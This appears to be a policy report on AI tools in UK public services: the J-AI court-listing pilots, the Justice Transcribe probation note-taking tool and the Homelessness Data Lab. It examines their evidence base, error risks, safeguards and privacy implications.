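Judges are responsible for listing, although court staff do most of the daily work. Each Crown Court centre has a Resident Judge who is in charge of its list. Listing officers, who work for HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), run the diary under that judge's direction.

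Until recently each court had its own methods. Since 1 October 2026 all 77 centres have had to follow the National Listing Framework, the first of its kind according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*. The rules are in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026). Priority depends on "the human impact of delay", meaning the harm that waiting would do to the people involved and to the fairness of the case. At the first main hearing, a judge puts each case in one of seven tiers:

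| Tier | Cases | Usual listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cases involving a death, or a highly vulnerable victim, witness or defendant | Fixed Date |
| 2 | Cases that delay is likely to damage, including most sexual offences, and trials of more than five days | Fixed Date |
| 3 | Other cases that need evidence from ordinary witnesses | Flexible Date |
| 4 | Cases that rely mainly on police or documentary evidence | Flexible Date |
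| 5 to 7 | Cases for a High Court judge, terrorism and economic crime | Fixed Date |

A Fixed Date means the court is highly confident that a judge and courtroom will be free that day. A Flexible Date trial starts at some point within a period of up to a week.

Courts must not list a trial unless they expect it to be ready in time. Four weeks before the trial week, the court publishes a provisional list. A week later, its staff meet prosecutors and the unit that looks after witnesses to check that each case is on course to be ready. The court publishes a firmer list two weeks before the trial week.

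Courts may still book more than one trial into the same slot, in case some don't go ahead. The framework bans the term "floater", which courts used for a trial without a courtroom of its own. According to the Law Gazette, Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, said in July that the reforms would end "the uncertainty of floating trials". Her claim is too strong, because a Flexible Date trial may still have to wait several days for a courtroom.

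### Why trials fail on the day

The Ministry of Justice (MoJ) counts a trial as effective if it starts on the planned day. A trial is "cracked" if it is no longer needed, usually because the defendant pleads guilty or the prosecution drops the case. An ineffective trial needs a new date. Of the 7,766 Crown Court trials between April and June 2026, 44% were effective, 31% were cracked and 25% were ineffective, according to the MoJ. In 2019, half were effective.

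The most common reason for an ineffective trial is overlisting, when a court books more trials than it can hear. The Ministry of Justice found that overlisting caused 26% of ineffective trials, or about 470, in the last quarter of 2025. Absent defendants caused 11% and unprepared prosecutors 10%.

Courts deliberately list more trials than they can hear because so many crack, meaning the case is resolved without a trial. Booking one trial for each courtroom would leave some rooms empty, while booking two sometimes forces the court to send victims and witnesses home. Better information could reduce both problems.

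These percentages leave out vacated trials, which courts remove from the list before the trial date. Courts vacated more than 6,000 trials in the first quarter of 2026, a record, according to Solicitor News' *Court delays persist despite rise in crown court disposals, new statistics reveal*. But a third of the trials vacated in late 2025 were no longer needed because the defendant had pleaded guilty, and an early plea gives the court time to reuse the slot.

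### What J-AI does, and what is still a guess

In *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, Lammy said J-AI would flag cases that need action from the court, estimate how long each case will take and find room for additional cases. The technology comes from the NHS, which uses it to cut waiting times. The June press release added that J-AI would identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. Ministers have not explained how the software does any of this, but the new listing rules give some clues.

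| Question | Published | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| What data does it read? | "All the information and data available to the judiciary" | Time estimates, numbers of defendants and witnesses, custody deadlines, readiness certificates and records of past trials |
| How does it find trial-ready cases? | Nothing | It looks for missing certificates and missed deadlines, and perhaps compares the case with past trials that failed |
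| How does it group hearings? | It puts similar ones together | It matches them by offence, length and type of evidence |
| Who uses it? | Judges and listing officers | Listing officers see the suggestions first and take the difficult ones to a judge |

The inferences about data come mainly from two documents. The framework lets the Senior Presiding Judge, who oversees the running of the courts, require lawyers to supply "structured data" about their cases. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026) asks courts to record each case's tier, time estimate, custody deadline and readiness and, if a trial fails, the reason. J-AI would need much of this information to work.

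Courts already group some cases without AI, using "blitz courts" to hear similar cases together over a short period. Ministers said in February that London's blitz courts would begin in April with cases of assault on emergency workers. Lammy said grouping cases this way also encourages defendants who intend to plead guilty to do so earlier.

### What is left to the judge

The framework describes listing as "a judicial responsibility and function", in line with the judges' October position statement on AI. A judge decides the tier and whether the date is fixed or flexible. Only a judge can move one trial to make way for a more urgent one, and any trial the court does not have time to hear must go back before a judge. Listing officers can agree minor date changes if both sides consent and the Resident Judge's rules allow it.

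If J-AI suggested postponing a burglary trial to make room for a rape trial, the listing officer would have to refer the choice to a judge. According to the guidance, management data "must not be used to override a judicial decision".

This is a strong safeguard against software changing the list by itself, but a weaker one against poor suggestions, because a judge who sees two possible dates may not know that the tool has missed a better third one. The guidance requires listing officers to give judges "clear and neutral" information. J-AI could meet the same standard by giving reasons for its suggestions and showing the alternatives it rejected.

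### Four cases and two courtrooms

Suppose a court has two courtrooms and four trials to hear in a week. A robbery trial fills one courtroom for all five days. Of the other three, a burglary trial takes two days and two trials for assaulting police officers take a day and a half each. A trial can start at lunchtime only if its lawyers and witnesses are already at court.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
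|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom 1 | Robbery | Robbery | Robbery | Robbery | Robbery |
| Courtroom 2, assaults apart | First assault | First assault, then empty | Burglary | Burglary | Empty |
| Courtroom 2, assaults together | First assault | First assault, then second assault | Second assault | Burglary | Burglary |

If the court lists the assault trials separately, there isn't enough time on Friday for the second one, so it has to wait for another week. If the court lists them together with the same prosecutor, the second can begin as soon as the first ends, and the court hears four trials instead of three. This works only if the time estimates are right. If the first assault trial took an extra half day, the burglary trial could not finish on Friday.

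A wrong readiness estimate would also spoil the plan. Suppose J-AI marks the burglary case as ready because the prosecution has filed its certificate, but a forensic report is still missing. The judge finds out on Thursday morning and has to postpone the trial. The listing officer fills Friday with sentencing hearings, but Thursday is wasted, and the witnesses have to come back months later. Staff might have prevented this by asking about the report at the meeting three weeks before the trial.

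### Predicting which trials will crack

Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, suggested a more ambitious use in June, telling a House of Lords committee that AI might "in due course" predict which cases would crack, either at the first main hearing or at trial, the Law Gazette reported. She said good listing officers already try to do this.

The benefit would come from double-booking more carefully. Suppose a court knows that two trials each have an independent 60% chance of cracking on the day. If it books only one, the courtroom has a 60% chance of standing empty. Booking both cuts that chance to 36%, but adds a 16% chance that both trials go ahead and one has to be turned away. The judge would still have to decide whether the saved court time is worth the risk to witnesses, even if the estimates were perfectly accurate.

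Real estimates would be less accurate. A defendant may change their mind when a key witness arrives at court, and nothing in the case file would show this in advance. To be worth using, the software should also predict better than an experienced listing officer, so HMCTS would need to compare the two.

### Pressure on defendants

In its *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), the Judiciary of England and Wales rejected a proposal from Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge who led the review. He wanted judges to indicate the likely sentence for a guilty plea in almost every Crown Court trial, even if the defence had not asked. The judiciary objected partly because some defendants might feel pushed into pleading guilty when they otherwise would not.

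Predicting pleas could have a similar effect. A defendant whose trial shares a slot with another may conclude that the court expects a guilty plea. The framework also allows Short Trial Courts, which can give earlier dates to cases with a realistic chance of ending without a full trial. If J-AI chose those cases, defendants who insisted on a trial might wait longer than those it predicted would plead guilty.

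The guidance partly addresses this concern, as it tells listing officers not to treat a possible early end to a case as certain without "clear and reliable information". But ministers have not said who would see a prediction. The simplest protection would be to show it only to the people arranging the list, not to the prosecutor or the trial judge.

### Local differences and biased records

Courts do not all measure the length of a trial in the same way. The Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2026) measured it from jury selection until the jury retired to consider its verdict. The national rules also count the jury's deliberation time. Software trained on Manchester's estimates could therefore set aside too little time for trials elsewhere.

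Some useful knowledge may not be in the records. In many areas, listing officers work closely with the clerks who manage barristers' diaries, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to Consultation on Criminal Courts Listing* (2025). A clerk may warn that a barrister is stuck in another trial long before anyone enters it in a database. A national tool could make courts more consistent, but they could lose some of this knowledge if listing officers stopped talking to clerks.

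J-AI could also repeat courts' old habits. For example, a court short of courtrooms may have regularly postponed drug trials. Its records would show many postponed drug trials, and the software might wrongly predict that such cases will rarely be ready. The court would then postpone more of them, which would seem to confirm the prediction.

The framework reduces these risks by setting common terms and priorities. Recording why each trial failed also lets developers tell whether the case was not ready or no courtroom was available. But older records will keep their flaws, and many existing cases have no tier yet because judges assign one only at the next hearing. HMCTS would still need to check J-AI's errors by area, offence and type of defendant.

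### Leveson's plan for a national system

The listing framework and the AI tool follow from Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, which found that the worst-affected courts were listing trials into 2030. The second part of the review, published in February 2026, called for a national framework with "an objective weighting" for each factor, designed so that developers could easily turn it into a digital tool. It also recommended using AI for scheduling. LexisNexis describes a proposal to build a national scheduling tool into the courts' existing Common Platform.

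Judges accepted the framework but chose tiers instead of numerical weights. Software can easily apply some rules, such as putting a case that fits both Tier 2 and Tier 3 in the higher tier. It would struggle to decide whether delay would have an "exceptional impact" on a particular victim, which is part of the Tier 1 test. The tiers make listing harder to automate, but they leave the most sensitive decision to a person who can hear from both sides.

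Leveson also wanted courts to move cases between centres more often to use spare capacity. The framework allows this, and a national tool could find an empty courtroom that a local listing officer would not know about. Staff would still have to consider whether witnesses could travel there.

HMCTS has tried to build a single national listing tool before. It planned to include criminal courts in its ListAssist system, but its later account of where the system is used does not mention them. HMCTS reports that ListAssist now covers all civil and family courts and tribunals, while magistrates' courts in Wales and the South East received a separate scheduling tool in early 2025.

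### The pilots in Preston and Isleworth

The pilots are at Preston Crown Court in Lancashire and Isleworth Crown Court in west London. According to the UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), a ministerial statement from February, the developers want to give listing officers better information about how long cases are likely to take. Lammy described a broader set of functions. The Law Gazette reported that Sackman tried the tool and called it "seriously exciting", but her praise is weak evidence that it works.

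In March, Sackman told Parliament how HMCTS would judge the pilot (*HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026). The criteria include less administrative work, quicker and more consistent listing, fewer errors and better use of courtrooms. HMCTS will also ask judges and staff whether they find the tool usable and have confidence in it. None of the listed criteria covers pressure on defendants or unequal treatment. In a separate answer, Sackman promised that any wider use would include ways to identify, challenge and correct errors.

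No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. In July the judiciary was still working with HMCTS to "explore" AI for listing, which suggests nobody had yet approved a national rollout. Sackman expected HMCTS to publish a formal evaluation only if the project went ahead, so if the pilot failed, the public might never learn why.

J-AI's effect will also be difficult to isolate. The cap on sitting days ended in April, and the new listing rules started in October. Either change could affect the number of ineffective trials. HMCTS could partly allow for this by comparing Preston and Isleworth with similar courts that do not have the tool.

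## Justice Transcribe in the Probation Service

While two courts are still testing J-AI, probation officers across England and Wales already use Justice Transcribe. The Ministry of Justice (MoJ) built the tool with HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), its agency for prisons and probation. *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations* (So, 2025) reported plans in October 2025 to give it to 1,000 officers. HMPPS extended it to all probation officers in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News. The MoJ's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress page, lists more than 12,000 officers and 1.5 million summarised meetings by 14 September.

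### From a conversation to a case record

Some of the people probation officers supervise have left prison on licence, meaning they must follow certain conditions or risk going back. Suppose a man on licence must stay away from his former partner's street, and he tells his officer, "I haven't been down her road since August."

The MoJ has published only an outline of what happens next, so some details here come from the way similar tools work:

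1. Before the meeting starts, the officer should tell the man that the tool will record it, and why. The MoJ does not appear to have published the wording of this notice or explained what happens if he objects.
2. The officer starts the recording.
3. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
4. A language model shortens the transcript into a structured summary, perhaps with headings for housing, work and licence conditions.
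5. The officer reads the summary and corrects it.
6. The officer enters the approved version in the man's case record.

Probation staff keep these records in a system called nDelius. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), nDelius now has an AI search function that finds notes with a similar meaning even if the wording is different. A new officer could therefore find the sentence about the man's former partner long after the meeting.

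The MoJ does not appear to have published how long it keeps the audio recordings or who can listen to them. It could do so in the tool's entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's system for explaining how public bodies use algorithms. But the progress page still listed that entry as "pending" about six months after every officer had received the tool.

### How long is a calendar day?

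In June the UK government said Justice Transcribe could free up "the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days" a year. At 24 hours per calendar day, that would be 450,000 hours. If the government meant working days of 7.4 hours, the saving would be 138,750 hours.

The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), published the day before Lammy's speech, forecasts a saving of around 450,000 hours, which shows that the first reading is correct. Those hours equal about 60,800 working days, so the government's choice of unit made the benefit look smaller. Dunton (2026), in *Lammy*, reported a saving of "tens of thousands of staff days", which fits the forecast better than the government's own wording.

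The saving for each officer is modest on either reading. The table assumes 12,000 officers.

| Length of a "day" | Total hours a year | Hours per officer a year | Minutes per officer a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 450,000 | 37.5 | 43 |
| 7.4 hours | 138,750 | 11.6 | 13 |

Even 43 minutes a week would be useful across a whole service. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, 450,000 hours is the annual working time of about 275 officers.

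But the figure is a forecast, and the MoJ warns that it is "not a measure of observed time saved". It depends on how many officers use the tool, how many meetings they hold and how much time they save in each. The MoJ usually assumes a saving of ten minutes a meeting, which means officers would have to summarise 2.7 million meetings a year to reach the forecast. They are close to that, having summarised about 700,000 between 2 June and 14 September, a rate of roughly 2.5 million a year. The ten-minute assumption is harder to defend, and if the true saving is five minutes, the total falls by half.

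### Where the ten minutes come from

The official totals for hours already saved all use the same assumption. The MoJ calculated the first three figures below, and the fourth comes from applying the same method to the September count.

| Data up to | Meetings summarised since 7 October 2025 | Hours saved at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 133,000 |
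| 29 July 2026 | 1.2 million | 200,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1.5 million | 250,000 |

In February the Ministry of Justice called the 25,000 hours "an illustrative estimate only". The figure did not allow for differences in the length or type of meeting, how officers used the tool or the quality of the summaries. The ministry repeated this warning with its July data.

Politicians and press officers often left it out. Lammy, quoted in the Justice AI Unit's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*, presented the 25,000 hours as time already saved. The MoJ later reported that the tool "has saved" more than 160,000 hours, according to Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*. These totals rise whenever officers use the tool more, whether or not it saves them any time.

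The pilots provide limited evidence on time saved. The Justice AI Unit tested the tool in Wales and in Kent, Surrey and Sussex, and reported a 75% cut in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite a later figure of 50%. A saving of ten minutes per meeting would mean that officers previously spent about 13 minutes on notes if the cut was 75%, or 20 minutes if it was 50%. Both are plausible, but the MoJ does not appear to have published the sample size or said whether anyone timed the officers or only asked them.

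Staff seem to like the tool. By June they had left more than 63,000 reviews in the app, averaging 4.7 out of 5. These reviews were voluntary, and the MoJ cautions against treating them as representative.

The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, a case study from October 2026, presents the project as a practical example for other public bodies. It recommends involving frontline staff and testing tools before a wider launch, according to Scottish Legal News. Staff reported the benefits it describes, such as less time spent on notes and better records.

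As with the AI legal assistants, a fair test would need a comparison group and have to count the time spent checking the output. It should also check whether work shifts to other people. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe how Hertfordshire police tried using language models to write witness statements. Officers saved time, but their colleagues and prosecutors had more versions of each statement to disclose.

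Ministers also need to decide what the saved time is for. The June press release promised more time for monitoring offenders. Six months earlier, Jo Farrar, the MoJ's most senior official, had told MPs that digital innovations could help bridge the gap in staff numbers, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Officers can't use the same 43 minutes both to take on more cases and to spend longer with the offenders they already supervise.

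### Errors in similar tools

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Justice Transcribe's accuracy. The closest evidence comes from social work, where staff use similar tools to record sensitive conversations. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* says the main study, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, "has many resonances with probation".

Researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026). Most social workers were enthusiastic, and many said the tools gave them more time for the people they worked with. But they had also caught serious mistakes. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026), who works for the Institute, lists "gibberish" around names and false reports that someone had suicidal thoughts. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a document, while others spent hours.

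The interviews show that these errors happen but not how often, and people could only describe the mistakes they had noticed.

In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, Hilborne (2026) reports an explanation from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that language models in transcription tools fill gaps when the sound is poor or there is a long silence. This makes the text more readable but fabrication more likely. Long silences are not unusual in probation meetings, especially when an officer asks about something the person would rather not discuss.

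Omissions are harder to notice. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems, compared with men's, when it summarised care notes. A probation summary could omit a warning in the same way. If a man says he is drinking every night and the summary records only that he "discussed alcohol use", the summary is accurate, but the next officer won't know that anything is wrong.

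Neither study could measure how well the tools handle accents, because one relied on interviews and the other on written notes. The MoJ does not appear to have published error rates by accent. It should, because if the software transcribes some people's speech less accurately, their records will contain more mistakes and their officers will need longer to check them. Parker found that councils buying these tools had no detailed information comparing the tools' accuracy or bias.

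Speech recognition and language models have improved since 2025, so Justice Transcribe may make fewer errors than the tools in these studies. Only a test on real probation meetings would show how many it makes.

### Why one wrong sentence matters

Suppose the software misses the end of "haven't" and the summary says the man has been down his former partner's road since August. The record would then contain an apparent breach of his licence, and HMPPS could recall him to prison for it.

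According to figures MPs discussed in December 2025, prisons in England and Wales held 13,583 recalled prisoners, 15% of all prisoners and 49% more than in June 2021. Farrar told MPs that the two main reasons for recall were breaking licence conditions and failing to keep in touch. Officers' notes can be important evidence of both.

The officer who held the meeting would probably notice this mistake. The danger is greater if that officer approves the summary in a hurry and then leaves, because the next officer has only the record. This is a realistic worry in a service with high staff turnover. Kim Thornden-Edwards, the chief probation officer, told MPs that inspectors had found the vast majority of recall decisions to be right, but those inspections were in 2020 and 2023, before officers had the tool.

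An error can also make someone look less dangerous than they are. If the man had threatened his former partner and the summary left out the threat, a later risk assessment might not mention her.

But the old records were not a high standard to match. According to figures an MP put to Farrar, staff adequately assessed the risk of harm in only 28% of cases, down from 60% in 2018–19. Poor notes are probably not the only reason, but an officer typing up a meeting from memory at the end of a long day also leaves things out. Parker accepts that a transcription tool, used responsibly, might do at least as well as a stretched social worker. A fair test would compare both the officers' notes and the tool's notes with the audio.

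### Checking the summary and keeping the audio

The main safeguard is the officer's check, but an officer who listens to the whole meeting again loses the time the tool is meant to save. Officers who only glance at the summary before approving it may miss an error. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that heavy workloads could encourage officers to trust the software too much. Parker wants employers to set aside some of the saved time for checking instead of treating all of it as an efficiency gain.

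The recording would settle most disputes if HMPPS still had it. Lefley warns that some tools used in social work delete audio within 30 days, so a family court cannot check whether a parent said something. Deletion also helps people deny things they did say. By contrast, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it.

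Keeping every recording would also cause a problem, because it would create a huge archive of private conversations that other agencies might want to use. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each recording until the person has had a chance to read and correct the summary, and longer if anyone relies on the meeting for a recall or a court report. Lefley thinks it is unrealistic to expect companies to redesign their products, but the MoJ doesn't have that excuse because it built Justice Transcribe itself.

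The man in the example is the person most likely to spot the missing "n't", but the published ratings come only from staff. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) points out that researchers have paid much less attention to the public's views than to those of staff.

In a paper commissioned by HM Inspectorate of Probation, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues propose a published checklist that HMPPS would have to complete before adopting any AI tool and keep under review afterwards. The checklist would also allow for withdrawing a tool that causes harm. Police chiefs already have a similar list. Justice Transcribe has already launched, but HMPPS could still complete a checklist before the tool's next uses. For example, the MoJ is piloting a version that drafts notes of interviews for pre-sentence reports, which help judges choose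 a sentence. Staff review these notes, which are only one source for the report, but a mistake could still affect whether someone goes to prison.

### The tribunal version

The MoJ is also using the technology in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where judges hear appeals against Home Office decisions. The tool transcribes evidence, arguments and spoken decisions during a hearing and turns them into case notes. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* reported less paperwork and faster preparation of decisions in the early pilots, but gave no figures.

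In June the government said it was still trialling the tool. By the autumn the MoJ had named it Judicial Transcribe and extended it to the whole chamber. Its transparency entry was also "pending".

Asylum hearings are difficult for software to transcribe because many people speak through an interpreter and the names of people and places come from dozens of languages. A judge may doubt someone's account because two dates don't match, so a transcription error in a date could damage an honest person's case. The judge should catch the error because they heard the evidence, and they remain responsible for the decision under the judiciary's October rules.

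The most useful evidence on accuracy may come from the Crown Court, where contractors currently produce the official transcripts. The Ministry of Justice announced a study, separate from the planned AI legal assistants, of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the required standard at lower cost. Because a court transcript must record what people said, the study should produce a measured error rate, which the probation figures do not include. The ministry does not appear to have published any results.

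### Lessons from the AI Exemplars

Justice Transcribe was part of the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a group of projects that Starmer's government began in summer 2025 to try out AI across public services. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviewed the programme two days after Lammy's speech. It still gave the probation total as 150,000 meetings, although the MoJ had published the figure of 800,000 three days earlier.

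GDS concluded that departments could find good uses for AI and run successful pilots, but that extending them was "slow and resource intensive". Teams had trouble showing early on that their projects were worth the money, and had problems with procurement and with data that was not ready to use.

Justice Transcribe is an exception, since it went from 1,000 officers to all of them in about five months. Building it in-house probably helped, because the MoJ did not have to choose and buy a finished product. The MoJ also expanded the tool faster by assuming a saving instead of measuring it first.

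GDS also found that departments were repeating one another's work, and transcription may be an example. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists Justice Transcribe among the Exemplars alongside Minute, a government tool that takes notes for councils. Probation and social work need different summaries, but both teams must handle poor sound, unfamiliar names and invented text. They could share test recordings and results even if they kept separate products.

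The government responded by backing fewer, larger projects, such as AI tutors for schools and tools that help NHS staff read scans. This should reduce duplication and make it easier to pay for proper evaluation. Evaluation also matters more for these projects, because a fault in a national tool affects everyone who uses it. The MoJ is now also considering Justice Transcribe for prisons and policing, and could measure the time saved and the errors there before giving the tool to everyone.

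## The Homelessness Data Lab

The Homelessness Data Lab has more than 25 member organisations, which plan to run short projects in Homewards' six locations. Unlike Justice Transcribe, the lab has no finished product.

According to LandAid, which runs the Lab with Homewards and Salesforce, the projects should improve coordination between frontline services, shorten response times, explain why people become homeless and direct people to help at the first signs of trouble.

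The government's role in the Lab is unclear. Computer Weekly's *Prince William charity and Salesforce set up data lab to tackle homelessness* (2026) names the housing ministry as a participant, along with councils and the charities Crisis, Centrepoint, Centre for Homelessness Impact and Homeless Link. The ministry does not appear to have announced any money, staff or data for the Lab.

Councils have a more obvious role, because people who are losing their homes go to them for help. Zahra Bahrololoumi, head of Salesforce in the UK and Ireland, spoke of "years and years' worth of anonymised data" about people who had presented themselves as homeless, according to The Royal Foundation's *Prince William joins tech leaders at London Tech Week* (2026). That data probably comes from councils, or from the ministry's national collection of council cases. Councils would also have to act on much of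 what the Lab finds.

### Four kinds of project

The Lab's plans fall into four groups, and only some of them involve predicting anything.

| Kind of project | Known example | Who would use the result | Position at the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping need by area | Map of NatWest and census data | Councils and charities planning services | Demonstrated |
| Mapping need by area | Experiments on anonymised homelessness records | Lab members studying causes | Planned |
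| Sharing records between services | None named | Caseworkers and outreach teams | A stated aim |
| Flagging individuals | None in the Lab | Council staff who help people keep their homes | Discussed |
| AI agents for administration | Salesforce agents with Homeless Link | Staff of homelessness services | Planned |

The experiments on anonymised records are closest to mapping because they look for patterns without naming anyone. Developers could later use the results to help build a predictive model, software that uses past records to estimate how likely an event is for a person or household.

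Prince William saw the map at London Tech Week. IBTimes UK's *Prince William Homelessness Battle*, citing The Mirror, describes a system that uses banking data from 5.4 million anonymous NatWest customers. Most of the banking data had been combined with census data to identify parts of Scotland where people had a higher risk of homelessness.

This was probably a version of the Economic Wellbeing Explorer, made by the Edinburgh organisation Smart Data Foundry. The Explorer is also a map, uses NatWest data from about 5 million accounts and started in Scotland. In late 2025 it showed that 43% of account holders in North East England had less than £100 in the bank at least twice in a month, according to Scottish Business News. The figure was 41% in South East Wales, which includes the Homewards location of Newport, and 40% in Yorkshire and the Humber, which includes the Homewards location of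 Sheffield.

East Renfrewshire Council tried the Explorer before the Lab existed, combining it with its own records of requests for financial support. The map showed widespread need, so the council opened a project for families with young children to the whole area instead of only the most deprived parts. The council did not report whether fewer families lost their homes.

The Explorer has two gaps that matter to the Lab. It covers only Great Britain, so it would not help in Northern Ireland, another Homewards location. It also covers only one banking group's customers, so it leaves out people without a bank account, who may be among those at greatest risk.

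Other projects have already combined homelessness records. LOTI's *Phase 2 Rough Sleeping Strategic Insights Tool DPIA* (2025) describes a London tool that combines homelessness applications, outreach workers' contacts and records from support services, so that users can follow people through several systems. MHCLG's *Better Outcomes through Linked Data* (2025) describes how Cheshire West and Chester Council linked its homelessness cases to its rough sleeping team's records.

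The idea of flagging individuals at risk attracted the most attention at the launch. Prince William told technology companies that data from banking apps could reveal potential homelessness before it happened. The full headline of the IBTimes UK article says banking apps "will track vulnerable families", but the Lab has announced no such project.

Linda Gibbs of Bloomberg Associates, a consultancy that advises cities, described a Los Angeles scheme that alerted welfare services when someone took custody of their grandchildren but did not collect the benefits due to them. Welfare services then offered help. Spotting unclaimed benefits is much easier than predicting homelessness, because the problem is specific and the solution is to claim the money.

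The AI agents are for paperwork. TechRadar's *Prince William's Homewards programme wants to use big data and AI* (2026) reports that Salesforce will deploy them with Homeless Link, the membership body for frontline homelessness services, to give staff more time with people who need help. Homeless Link already offers its members case-management software built on Salesforce, where the agents would most likely work. If so, they would have access to named people's files, which could create considerable privacy risks even if they only did administration.

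Some demonstrations can't be classified because the announcements don't describe the products. Five entrepreneurs pitched products at the event, and The Royal Foundation promised a stand showing projects that partners were already piloting, in *Homewards brings homelessness prevention to London Tech Week 2026* (2026). NatWest lets customers declare that they have no fixed address, but that is an existing banking service, not a Lab project.

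### Why a map and a flag raise different privacy questions

A council can use an area map without knowing whose data is in it. The bank removes identifying details before Smart Data Foundry receives the records. The Scottish data behind the Explorer includes how often an account is overdrawn and an estimate of annual income (Smart Data Foundry, *Economic Wellbeing*, 2026). Researchers need ethics approval to use the data and have to work in a secure system.

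Someone could still recognise a customer in a small neighbourhood, for example from an unusually high income. Customers may also not know that the bank shares their data. According to Smart Data Foundry's *Breaking Down Data Barriers*, the organisation relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. A map can also harm a whole neighbourhood if lenders or landlords use it to avoid its residents.

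A flag has to name the person so that somebody can contact them, which rules out removing names as a way to protect them. People who are flagged need limits on who sees the flag, what those who see it may do with it and how long they keep it, as well as a way to object.

Mistakes also have different effects. A slightly wrong map might lead a council to open an advice centre in the second-neediest area, while a wrong flag might lead a stranger to phone someone about debts they don't have, or a bank to treat a reliable customer as a bad risk.

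Having less than £100 in the bank twice in a month is a reasonable sign of need across an area, but it is far too broad to identify individuals at risk of homelessness. It would flag 40% of account holders in Sheffield's region, most of whom are presumably not about to become homeless. Earlier trials have tested whether more detailed records work better.

### From a missed payment to an offer of help

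The Lab has not published an example of how a warning would lead to help. Homewards named a missed bill, a child missing school and an online search for help as warning signs in a social media post, reported in The News International's *Prince William reacts to Homewards major initiative* (2026). An invented case shows what using these signs would involve.

Carys lives with her nine-year-old son in a rented flat in Newport. Her employer cuts her hours, and in May her rent payment fails. Her son misses several days of school because she can't afford the bus. One evening she searches online for help with rent arrears.

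| Warning sign | Who knows about it | What they would have to share with the council's housing team |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rent payment | Her bank and her landlord | Carys's name, contact details and the missed payment |
| School absences | The school | Her son's name, address and attendance record |
| Online search | The search company | Her identity and what she searched for |

A caseworker, perhaps prompted by a predictive model, would put these signs together and phone Carys. If she accepted help, the caseworker could check whether she was missing any benefits, look for a grant and ask the landlord to let her pay the arrears in instalments. That request would mean telling the landlord something about her income, but by then Carys could agree to it.

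Carys had not agreed to anything before the phone call, which is the hardest part to justify. Each sign could also have an innocent explanation. She might have changed banks, and her son might have had flu. The three signs together are more convincing than one, but combining them would require more organisations to share more about her and her child.

A less intrusive first step would be for the bank's app to show Carys a link to the council's housing team when the payment failed. The search company could put the same link above her results. Carys would decide whether to contact the council, and no company would have to pass on her name. This would fit the Lab's aim of directing people to help. It would miss people who ignore messages from their bank, perhaps including some of those in most trouble, but the Lab could test it first to find out how many.

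### Safeguards the Lab has promised

Homewards promises that the Lab will explore "ethical" and "responsible" uses of data, and that people who have been homeless will help design, deliver and evaluate its projects. The second promise is more concrete. Someone who has hidden rent arrears from their family, for example, can tell a bank whether a message about the arrears would seem helpful or threatening. But Homewards has not said how many people will take part or whether they could stop a project they thought was harmful.

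Another safeguard is the use of anonymised records for the first experiments, but several years of detailed records can make a person recognisable even without a name. Bahrololoumi also said the Lab had the expertise to use data appropriately. That may be true, but it leaves unclear which uses the Lab would refuse.

Homewards' page for the Lab gave none of the following details on 1 September 2026, and neither Homewards nor its partners appear to have published them by early December:

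- a budget, including the value of Salesforce's help
- a timetable for the projects
- measures of success, such as how many more households keep their homes
- a privacy notice, explaining whose data the Lab uses and why
- a data protection impact assessment, which is a written assessment of privacy risks that organisations must complete before any high-risk use of personal data.

The Lab may not have had to write the last two yet if it has used only properly anonymised data. A council that joins a project could also publish its own. Other projects show that publishing them is practical. LOTI, which works on technology with London's councils, published the impact assessment for its rough sleeping tool. The government published its *Homelessness and rough sleeping using data to prevent homelessness privacy notice* for research in which people receive phone calls and can agree to an interview.

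Homewards has less excuse for not publishing the Lab's budget, timetable and measures of success, which would reveal no personal information. The speakers at the launch themselves thought the Lab would depend on people's trust and that transparency was very important, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Prince William emphasises mental health in Homewards push at London Tech Week* (2026).

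### How many people are homeless

At the launch, Homewards said more than 430,000 people in the UK were experiencing homelessness, half of them children. Bahrololoumi used the same number for people "facing" homelessness, which could also include those who still have a home.

England's official homelessness statistics mainly cover households that councils have a legal duty to help, according to *Statutory homelessness in England* (2026). The latest figures appear to be those for January to March 2026, published in August.

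| Figure | What it counts | Area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135,580 | Households in temporary accommodation on 31 March 2026 | England | Official |
| 177,530 | Children in temporary accommodation in the same release | England | Official |
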